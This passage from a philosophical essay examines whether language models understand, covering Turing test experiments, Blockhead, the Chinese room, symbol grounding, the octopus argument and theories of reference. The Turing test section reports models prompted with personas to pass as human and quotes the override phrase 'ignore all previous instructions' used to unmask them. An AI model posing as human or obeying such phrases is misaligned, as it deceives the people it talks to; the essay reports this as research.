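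Applying Kvanvig's condition to an AI model requires a substitute for central beliefs. One could use the claims that the model relies on consistently across many answers. But if the model affirms a claim in one wording and denies it in another, there may be no fact about whether the claim or its denial is central.

Wilkenfeld's view needs the least adjustment because it requires only a compact representation and the ability to use it. Chen and colleagues class it as a mixture of the model-based and ability-based accounts. Its drawback is that very simple systems, including a one-line formula, qualify to some degree.

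Pritchard's point about idealisations also suggests a test that does not depend on belief. A system that uses the rule for falling objects should be able to identify cases where the rule fails, such as a feather in a draught. If it can, it treats the rule as an idealisation for practical purposes.

### Deciding whether to trust an answer in a new case

Queloz and Beckmann suggest that asking only whether a system is reliable cannot replace these distinctions. In their example, a doctor cannot tell from a model's 95 per cent score whether to trust its diagnosis of an unusual case.

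She can learn little from the score about how a model will handle an unusual case like hers. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 cases, 50 of them unusual. One model gets all 950 ordinary cases right and every unusual one wrong. Another gets 903 of the ordinary cases and 47 of the unusual ones right. Both score 95 per cent, but the first is useless to her, while the second is right about 94 per cent of the time on cases like hers.

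She also cannot simply look up similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on the cause she is trying to find. Two patients with the same rash may have different diseases, and a single disease may cause different symptoms in different patients.

So she has to ask about the process that produced the answer. A complete mathematical description of that process will not help on its own, because the model multiplies matrices in the same way whether its diagnosis is excellent or absurd. Queloz and Beckmann go through the questions she might ask instead. She might ask whether the diagnosis would change if the causes of the disease were different, which is Woodward's question, or whether the model would still succeed on new cases with the same underlying structure, which is close to what Hills asks for. She might also ask whether the diagnosis fits the model's output about the course of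 the disease and its treatment, which concerns the connections Kvanvig describes, or whether the model has found a rule that covers many cases, which is the idea behind compression. Each question draws on an account of understanding, whether or not she uses the word. The same would be true for a judge with a machine's sentencing recommendation, or a professor choosing an AI tutor for students.

Those who think reliability is enough have a good reply to the point about similar cases, which is that the doctor can group past cases by something she already knows, even if she doesn't know the disease. If two specialists have disagreed about her patient, she can check how often the model was right in past cases where two specialists disagreed. Even if it was right in 90 of 100 such cases, her patient may belong to a group that the model always gets wrong, but she runs the same risk when she consults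 a human expert with a good record. Queloz and Beckmann also face the problem of similarity. They hold that a model understands a domain only across a specified range of cases, so someone has to judge whether this patient falls within that range.

Asking about a system's internal workings doesn't always mean asking whether it understands. An engineer who wants to know whether a water filter will remove a new pollutant cannot rely on its record with old ones. She looks at the size of the pores and the chemistry of the lining, and asks what would happen if the molecules were smaller. She is asking what makes the filter work and whether it will work in a new case, but nobody would say that the filter understands water. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a filter doesn't give answers, so there is no question of whether its answers fit together. That seems right, and it shows that their argument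 is strongest when a system gives many connected answers about, say, a disease, because a doctor's reasons for trusting the system will then closely resemble reasons for saying that it understands the disease. If the system gives only a single output, the doctor may just need to know in what range it is reliable and why.

### What a checked proof leaves out

The case for wanting only reliability is strongest in mathematics. In a formally checked proof, a program has verified that every step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the checker does not have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. In 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, many of them formally checked. The doctor's worry about an unusual case hardly arises for the checked results.

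In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that this was mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it. He compared them to people who first get access to a computer, print out the first 10,000 primes, and then realise that the list isn't what they really wanted.

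A small example shows what they could be missing. The first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 16, which is 4². The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². To prove it, note that the claim holds for *n* = 1, and that if it holds for *n*, adding the next odd number gives

*n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)²

so it holds for *n* + 1 as well. Anyone who can expand a bracket can check this. Now lay out one square tile, put three more round two of its sides to make a 2 × 2 square, then five more to make a 3 × 3 square. Each odd number is the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next.

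A reader who has seen this can answer Woodward's question, here what would happen if the numbers were even, while one who has only checked the algebra may not be able to. With even numbers, each border needs one extra tile, so the tiles form a rectangle with sides *n* and *n* + 1. The first four even numbers should therefore add up to 4 × 5, or 20, and they do. A good mathematician might get the same insight from the algebra, but a reader can check each line without it.

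Grimm makes a similar point with arithmetic. Someone who accepts from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth without seeing that it could not have been otherwise. Adding the message "this is necessarily so" would not help, because they could take that on trust too. A checked proof offers more, since it contains every step and a patient reader may find the idea in it. But a reader can accept each step and still miss how the steps work together, much as the boy could accept everything the fire chief told him.

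A checker also does not test whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Fermat's claim was about positive whole numbers. A formal version that allowed zero would be false, because 0³ + 2³ = 2³, and a version with contradictory assumptions would be trivial to prove. Someone who understands the question has to compare the formal statement with the original.

The checker would accept the proof whether the machine found the steps by trying enormous numbers of combinations or by using something like the picture with the tiles, so its acceptance doesn't show whether the machine understood the proof. A more informative test, based on Hills's similar cases, would be to change one assumption of the theorem and ask the system which steps of the proof still hold.

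## Imagined machines that answer correctly without understanding

Some philosophers think that anyone or anything that uses words correctly in every situation understands them, whatever process produces the words. Alan Turing and Ludwig Wittgenstein did the most to make this view attractive, although neither held it in quite this form. Ned Block and John Searle argued against it by imagining machines that use words perfectly but understand nothing.

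### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" because he found the words "machine" and "think" too unclear. He replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing, and the interrogator has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In today's Turing test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to say which is human.

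In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator can bring up any subject, so a machine that is good at only one thing will probably fail. Turing considered the objection that a machine might write a sonnet and feel nothing. He replied that nobody can observe another person's thoughts and feelings either, and that people normally assume that others think. He treated success in the game as enough for thought but not necessary, since a thinking machine might be bad at imitating people.

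Jones and Bergen (2026) tested current AI systems in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays research participants, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt asking them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that looks for keywords and fills in stock replies.

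The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the AI system for the human. Random guessing would give a share of 50%.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
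| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. The researchers later ran fifteen-minute conversations with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models passed at that length too. The test is stricter when interrogators talk to both partners at once. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which each interrogator talked to only one partner. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, but judged real people to be human more often.

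These results are weak evidence about understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can answer a vast range of questions that ELIZA can't. The persona prompt doubled the rate at which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human, without teaching it anything about the subjects they raised. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and some took ignorance as a sign of being human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

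A defender of Turing can fairly say that these interrogators were not very good at the game. Those who typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions were right most often, but few tried either. But Block's argument applies even if the interrogators are perfect.

### Meaning as use

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein suggested that for a large class of cases, though not for all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. If the assistant brings the right stone every time, even on new sites, it would be odd to wonder whether he knows what "slab" means. Wittgenstein also doubted that understanding is a hidden process behind correct use. A pupil learning to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 may have the right formula in mind and still misapply it. A teacher judges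 whether the pupil has understood by how he continues the series.

The philosopher Michael Dummett, quoted in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981), held that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with knowing the language with as much right as we credit a human being, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

Dummett's robot does more than exchange sentences. The builder's assistant shows that he understands "slab" by fetching slabs, which a chatbot doesn't do. So someone can accept that meaning is use and still deny that a machine that only processes text has mastered the use of "slab".

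### Block's table of conversations

Block first repairs the Turing test so that his argument does not depend on its weaknesses. Human judges can be too lenient. ELIZA was a very simple program, yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Judges can also be too harsh on an intelligent machine with an odd style. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that somebody can define a sensible reply. He also requires only the *capacity* to reply sensibly, because an intelligent being may be paralysed or choose to play the fool. The view he attacks is then that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

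By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, so a machine without it would hardly count as understanding the conversation. Block's argument against the view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, then every machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine could have that capacity just by looking up its replies in a table of all sensible conversations.
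3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence.

Philosophers call the machine Blockhead. Only a finite number of conversations are short enough for people to type in an hour. A large team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and prints its fourth sentence.

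Blockhead is like the LOOK-UP table for falling objects, but it has no gaps because it contains an entry for everything an interrogator could type. It can even handle questions about yesterday's news if the programmers have it play a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. An ability-based account of understanding that considers only how widely a system succeeds therefore implies that Blockhead understands.

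The argument depends mostly on the premise that Blockhead would not be intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant only because the grandmasters thought of them.

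Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could find answers that its designers never thought of, and that those answers would be its own. This is his reply to the objection that his argument would credit any machine's intelligence to its designers. He rules out at least one kind of process as intelligent but leaves the others open, so a machine need not work as people do. If humans met Martians who wrote good journal articles and made enjoyable films, he says, it would be mere prejudice to call them unintelligent because their psychology was different.

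Block admits that he can't say exactly what Blockhead lacks. He speaks of a "richness" of processing that may have to do with applying abstract principles, and points out that one can reject a definition of life that covers paper clips without having a better one. This seems a fair defence of a counterexample, but without a clear account of what Blockhead lacks, his argument gives no test for less crude machines.

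### The size of the table

Take a conversation of 1,000 characters, which is less than a page, in an alphabet of 30 characters that includes the space and a few punctuation marks. Each character can be any of the 30, so the number of possible strings is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. At one string per atom, the full list would need about 10¹³⁹⁷ such universes. Almost all of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁷⁷ would remain, still far more than the number of atoms.

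Block reaches a similar figure by counting sentences. He assumes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A machine could store less by keeping only one reply to each sequence of the interrogator's remarks. If half of the hundred sentences are the interrogator's, the number falls to 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still far too many to store. An interrogator can make five remarks in 10⁷⁵ ways and six in 10⁹⁰, so even if every atom in the universe stored one reply, there would be enough atoms for the replies to the first five remarks but not for those to the sixth.

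Whether this matters depends on what Block is arguing against. If someone defines intelligence as replying sensibly, Block needs only one case that makes sense and where the definition gives the wrong result, even if that case is physically impossible.

The Blockhead is less of a problem for someone who treats sensible replies as evidence of intelligence. Its lookup table would be too large to build, so a real machine that replies sensibly over a wide and unpredictable range must be producing its replies some other way. The table's size therefore strengthens the evidence, because it rules out the most obvious unintelligent explanation.

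Intelligence could also be defined as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block answers that this definition concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on the machine's internal processes. He adds that the condition is ambiguous. A clever variant of Blockhead might count as intelligent if a machine only has to delay the explosion for long enough, while human beings might not count as intelligent if the explosion must be avoided altogether.

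He is right that the amended view no longer rests on behaviour alone. But anyone mainly interested in machines that can exist can grant that process matters and still treat good conversation as evidence about that process.

### What a real model could look up

LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they hold roughly 6.5 trillion bits, far too few to store a table of conversations. Similar arithmetic shows which smaller tasks a model could do from memory. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so storing all their products would be easy. There are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of twelve-digit numbers, more than a hundred billion for every bit in the model. A model that reliably multiplied randomly chosen twelve-digit numbers would have to work out the products or pass them to a calculator.

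Most people ask about the same capital cities, illnesses and homework problems, and the training text is full of the answers. Block saw that this predictability makes imitation easier. Ordinary people misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject, so a machine could match them by combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks.

A language model could be a much better mixture of the same kind, with common answers in memory and some more general procedure for the rest. Block's argument is a reason to give less weight to correct answers when the questions are familiar than when they come from a range too large for the answers to be stored, though it does not show that any model is such a mixture. Small talk consists mostly of familiar questions, and a typical conversation in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests had only eight messages.

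### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues against what he calls "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. At the time, researchers at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers that he did not, although the story doesn't say so.

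Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a story and some questions, all in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows a rulebook in English that identifies Chinese characters only by shape and specifies which ones to pass out in response to others. The rules are so good that people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker. He also answers questions in English about an English story, which he knows is about a hamburger. His answers about the two stories look equally good from outside, but he doesn't know what the Chinese story is about.

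While he works on the Chinese story, he does everything a computer running the program would do. He concludes that if he doesn't understand Chinese by following the rules, neither does the computer. *Intentionality and Computationalism*, a defence of the view that minds are computations, calls this the "doing versus knowing" argument.

Searle later gave the argument as a series of premises, which SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, lists along these lines:

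1. Programs are formal. They specify operations on symbols by their shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is about something.
3. Form is not sufficient for content.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Form seems not to suffice for content, because one set of symbols can have any number of interpretations. A program that turns 3 and 4 into 7 may be counting sheep or votes, and nothing in the program determines which. The story of the room also lets readers imagine handling the symbols themselves and see that the content is missing.

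Searle accepts that a machine can understand, because he regards the brain as a machine and takes it to be a fact that certain brain processes produce intentionality. But he denies that a program alone could make a machine understand. He says an artificial mind would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain.

### Four replies to the Chinese room

Many critics think Searle was wrong to look for understanding in the man alone. According to the *systems reply*, the man is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand any Chinese.

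The man's own ignorance may not be a good guide to whether anything in his head understands the Chinese answers, because those answers express tastes and opinions that are not his. Suppose someone asks him in Chinese whether he likes tea, and the rules lead him to write that he drinks it every morning. He hates tea and has no idea that anyone has mentioned it.

Searle allows that one could speak of an English and a Chinese subsystem in the man, but says that the Chinese one knows only that certain squiggles follow others. In saying this, he assumes that form is not enough for content, which the story was supposed to support. His opponents have a similar difficulty, because their evidence that the Chinese subsystem understands is that it answers well, and the two sides disagree about whether answering well is enough.

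A computer on a desk has no contact with hamburgers, so the *robot reply* is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, which can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle says this already gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagines himself in the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing.

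His first point is correct, but it does not help him against real robots, because a real robot is more than a program. His second point again concludes that the whole robot doesn't know something because the man doesn't, so it is only as strong as his answer to the systems reply. Whether words need a connection to the world to mean anything, and what kind of connection, is a separate dispute.

Other critics propose a program that imitates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story and answers. They argue that if she understands, the program must too. Searle answers this *brain-simulator reply* by replacing the rulebook with a set of water pipes, in which each valve stands for a connection between neurons. The man follows instructions to open and close valves until Chinese answers come out. Neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle says the program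 copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

But Searle does not say what this power consists in. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pressed the point in a comment published with Searle's article. He imagined chips gradually replacing the cells in someone's brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. The person would go on talking as before. Searle seems committed to saying that at some stage the words would stop meaning anything, although neither the person nor their friends would report any change. The comparison with the storm doesn't settle this. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculation gives the same sum as a real one, and the dispute is about whether understanding is more like the storm or the calculation.

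Finally, the *other-minds reply* is Turing's point that people can judge whether others understand only from their behaviour, so behaviour should be enough evidence for machines too. Searle answers that he is asking what people attribute to others when they say that others have minds, not how they know it.

That is a good answer to someone who equates understanding with behaviour, but it works poorly against someone who only uses behaviour as evidence. A better response to the second view is that we know more about other people than how they behave. They have the same kind of brain as we do and learned to speak in much the same way, so similar answers are likely to have similar causes. We lack this background for machines, and, as Block's case shows, learning how a machine produces its answers can cancel the evidence those answers gave.

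### If the rulebook is a trained network

The rules in Searle's story match shapes with shapes, and readers naturally imagine that somebody wrote them. Nobody writes the rules of a language model, because training sets its weights. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that this difference defeats Searle's argument, because a network acquires a map of meanings, which his rulebook lacks.

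Nonzero illustrates this with a graph that has only two scales, how deadly an animal is and how fast it is. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The distance between two animals is then

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

which is about 3.2 for rattlesnake and scorpion and 7.3 for rattlesnake and tiger. In a language model the map has thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The model uses these positions to produce its answers. Many models also process images and can name an apple in a photograph, so Nonzero holds that they connect words with things as well as with other words. *Understanding* here means processing information in ways functionally comparable to those on which human understanding depends.

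Searle's side can answer that a trained network is still a program, so the man in the room can run it. His rulebook would contain weights and instructions for multiplying and adding, and he could do all the sums without learning that any of the numbers relate to tigers. He would see only the graph's coordinates, without the labels "deadly" and "fast" that help a reader, and a photograph would reach him as another list of numbers.

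In 1958 the philosopher Peter Winch denied that someone with a firm grasp of the statistical probabilities of Chinese words would therefore understand Chinese. In 1990 Searle extended his argument to networks by imagining a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one or more units in the network. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what the words mean.

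It makes no difference to the man whether a person or a training process produced his rulebook, but the learned map makes the systems reply more plausible. In the original story, the man seemed to be the only thing in the room that could understand, because it is easy to picture the rulebook as a thin list of instructions. Critics can now point to a network's internal organisation, which reflects, at least in part, how tigers differ from scorpions.

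Scale is another reason to distrust the picture of one man in a room. LLaMa-3.1-405B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, about 810 billion steps. At one step per second without a break, the man would take nearly 26,000 years to produce a single token and about five million years to produce an answer of two hundred tokens. The impression that nothing in the room understands comes from imagining a few minutes of this work. It may be right, but there is no reason to expect it to be reliable about the whole process.

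Nonzero goes too far in declaring Searle's argument dead. The model's map matters if content consists in having the right organisation and using it, but is irrelevant if content requires something that no arrangement of numbers provides. In the first case, researchers can investigate how good the map is and whether the model relies on it. Searle needs an independent reason for the second, stricter requirement, and the story of the room does not supply one.

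### Block's table and Searle's programs

Both arguments count against the claim that answering well is all there is to understanding, and both rely on the reader's judgment about a strange case. Someone willing to say that Blockhead or the room understands can reject that argument. This is harder to say of Blockhead, because people thought of all its replies in advance.

They disagree about machines that work out their answers. Nobody stored EQUATION's answers in advance, so the objection to Blockhead does not apply to it. Searle's objection still applies, because the man in the room can work out 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5² without knowing that the symbols have anything to do with falling.

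Block also doubts the intelligence of an imagined machine that uses no stored answers but predicts what a person will say by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. But he judges such cases by the process the machine uses, whereas Searle objects to all programs alike.

Discoveries about how a language model arrives at its answers could therefore confirm or remove Block's worry. Searle could accept them all and still object, because in his view they would only describe the form of the computation in more detail. Answering him requires explaining how symbols come to be about anything.

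## Reference to the world and conscious experience as requirements

The words in a book are about things only because people wrote them and other people can read them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that the same is true of the symbols in a computer program, whose apparent meaning is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads. He asked what a system would need for its symbols to have a meaning of their own.

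Harnad illustrates the problem with an English speaker who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition she looks up leads only to more characters. Code-breakers have deciphered ancient languages under similar conditions, but they already had a first language and knew a lot about the world. Harnad then supposes that the learner has no first language. He thinks her task is now impossible, and that a program that only manipulates symbols faces the same task.

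Harnad's solution connects a basic set of words to the senses. To learn the word "horse", a system first needs internal copies of what it sees, so that it can compare one sight with another. It must then learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. Further words can come from combining names. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the sentence "A zebra is a horse with stripes". Harnad thought neural networks might learn the features, so he did not consider grounding impossible for machines.

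Language models are neural networks, but that does not solve the symbol grounding problem for them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that a network trained only on text has vectors in place of symbols, and that these vectors reflect how words occur with other words. The network still connects words only to other words, not to the things they refer to.

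### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for "natural language understanding"). They call anything observable about language *form*, such as marks on a page or sounds. People produce form with a *communicative intent*, for instance to inform someone or to ask for help. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

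M ⊆ E × I

that pairs expressions *e* in E with the intents *i* in I that they can convey. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. A listener who hears "Open the window!" knows from English what kind of request it is, and works out from the situation which window the speaker means and perhaps why. The window is not a piece of language, so anyone who makes this step has to connect language with something else.

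In Bender and Koller's story, A and B live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help. Bender and Koller hold that even the earlier replies made sense only because A read a meaning into them.

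The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text has access only to form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. So such a system cannot learn meaning.

The third premise is the controversial one. Bender and Koller support it by imagining a model that has read all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but has no record of what any program did when it ran. They agree that asking this model to run a program would be absurdly unfair, because its training material leaves out what the programs mean.

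"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) cites findings that Dutch children who watch German television do not pick up German, and that babies learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from a recording. Television has pictures as well as speech, so these findings suggest that children need interaction more than they need pictures. The findings don't show that a system reading trillions of words also needs interaction.

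Bender and Koller expected the octopus's replies to fail eventually, because people always have new things to say and it cannot memorise a reply to each. When they described the bear attack to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models did better than this. By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted, language models often answered questions about coconut catapults plausibly. Bender and Koller had overlooked the possibility that a system could learn enough from form to work out new replies. They could still deny that good replies require meaning, as they do in discussing translation. They write that if a model trained on separate texts in two languages could translate accurately between them, then accurate translation would not require understanding. But the more tasks they treat this way, the less anyone can predict a system's errors from its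 lack of meaning.

The argument also applies only to systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, or from pairs of texts labeled with how one relates to the other. Current chatbots have had training of this sort, including on people's rankings of their answers, so the octopus does not represent them well.

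Bender remains sceptical of chatbots in general. In *The AI Con* (2025), a book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she calls them "synthetic text extruding machines", and Queloz and Beckmann still counted her among the deflationists in 2026. Her 2020 argument does not cover all chatbots, so she needs further arguments for this wider view. Other researchers disagree even about text-only models. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of researchers in the field agreed that such a model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

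### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can refer to something its user has never had contact with. They imagine Luke, a student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts it to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. Yet he has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything about anyone.

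Saul Kripke's explanation of such cases, which Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever summarise in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), relies on the history of the name. Someone names a person or thing, other people pass the name on, and a later speaker who uses it refers to whatever was originally named. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false. Her word "beech" refers to beeches because she uses it as her community does and defers to experts on which trees are beeches.

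Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has been talking about.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to a language model that has trained on Luke's sentence and then produces it. The words in its training text are more than shapes, because people wrote them to refer to things, and the words' histories lead back to those things. Neither the model nor Luke needs to know these histories. They think reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They find it plausible that it does, since models take part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways, but they don't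 claim to have proved it.

Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker who passed it on, and it is not clear that a language model intends anything. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention can be very slight, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to explain reference without this intention. Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition is enough. Lederman and Mahowald compare models to libraries, whose books are meaningful because people wrote them. They also raise a difficulty for this comparison. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts, and because no earlier speaker used those names, the model cannot have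 inherited what they refer to.

Mandelkern and Linzen close with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that his words refer to things in the outside world. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out and so has intentions that a model may lack.

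This reply makes reference easy to achieve, so reference adds little to understanding. The woman who confuses elms with beeches refers to both, but she understands very little about either. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model itself refers to anything, even if its words do. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a different question, whether a model can *learn* how words relate to the world. The octopus's word "coconut" may well refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not pick one out.

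### Meaning as conceptual role

Bender and Koller would count the octopus's inability to find a coconut as a lack of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that much of meaning has little to do with reference. "Justice" refers to nothing one can point at, and "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing at all, but people understand both. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used the two phrases without knowing they referred to the same thing.

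Even a word for an ordinary object may get its meaning mainly from other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill ask the reader to imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. People recognise all of these as stamps because, roughly, a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, a concept's meaning is its *conceptual role*, the way it connects with other concepts such as payment and delivery. Physics has a more exact example in

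f = m × a

which relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them. Most people who use the formula could not say what mass ultimately is.

Text is good evidence about conceptual roles because people use those roles when they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon, which gravity produced. Whether a model has recovered the roles depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so we cannot tell from its training objective. Colour is a useful test because it seems to depend so much on sight. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed GPT-3, a model without vision, a few colour names with the numerical codes that screens use, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. GPT-3 then did well when asked for the codes of other colours, which suggests that it had already learned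 from text how colours are related and needed only a few examples to match those relations to the codes.

However, the same pattern of relations can fit more than one world. Suppose a map accurately shows how towns are arranged from east to west, but not which side is east. Its mirror image preserves the same relations, and only contact with the land can show which version is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this as a general objection, since indefinitely many networks of concepts are equally coherent. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, "water" has the same role as on Earth but refers to a different substance.

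Millière and Buckner add that if a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, any change of belief could change the meaning of every word. They also note that Block's version of the theory includes connections with sensory input and behaviour, which text-only models do not straightforwardly have. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also argues that a theory of meaning based on inference still requires some link with the world, such as learning to say "This is a cat" when a cat is present.

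Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. In their view, the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut, much as people had an incomplete concept of water before they discovered it was H₂O. This seems a better description than saying the octopus has no concept at all, but the missing part matters a great deal if the octopus needs to find a coconut.

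### How training could give internal states content

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection between a model's internal states and the world. They distinguish five things that researchers have called grounding. Four of them link a word to other representations, which may be stored sights and movements, other words, database entries, or an understanding two speakers have reached in conversation. These links don't explain how any of the representations comes to be about the world. Only the fifth, *referential grounding*, connects a representation with the thing it represents.

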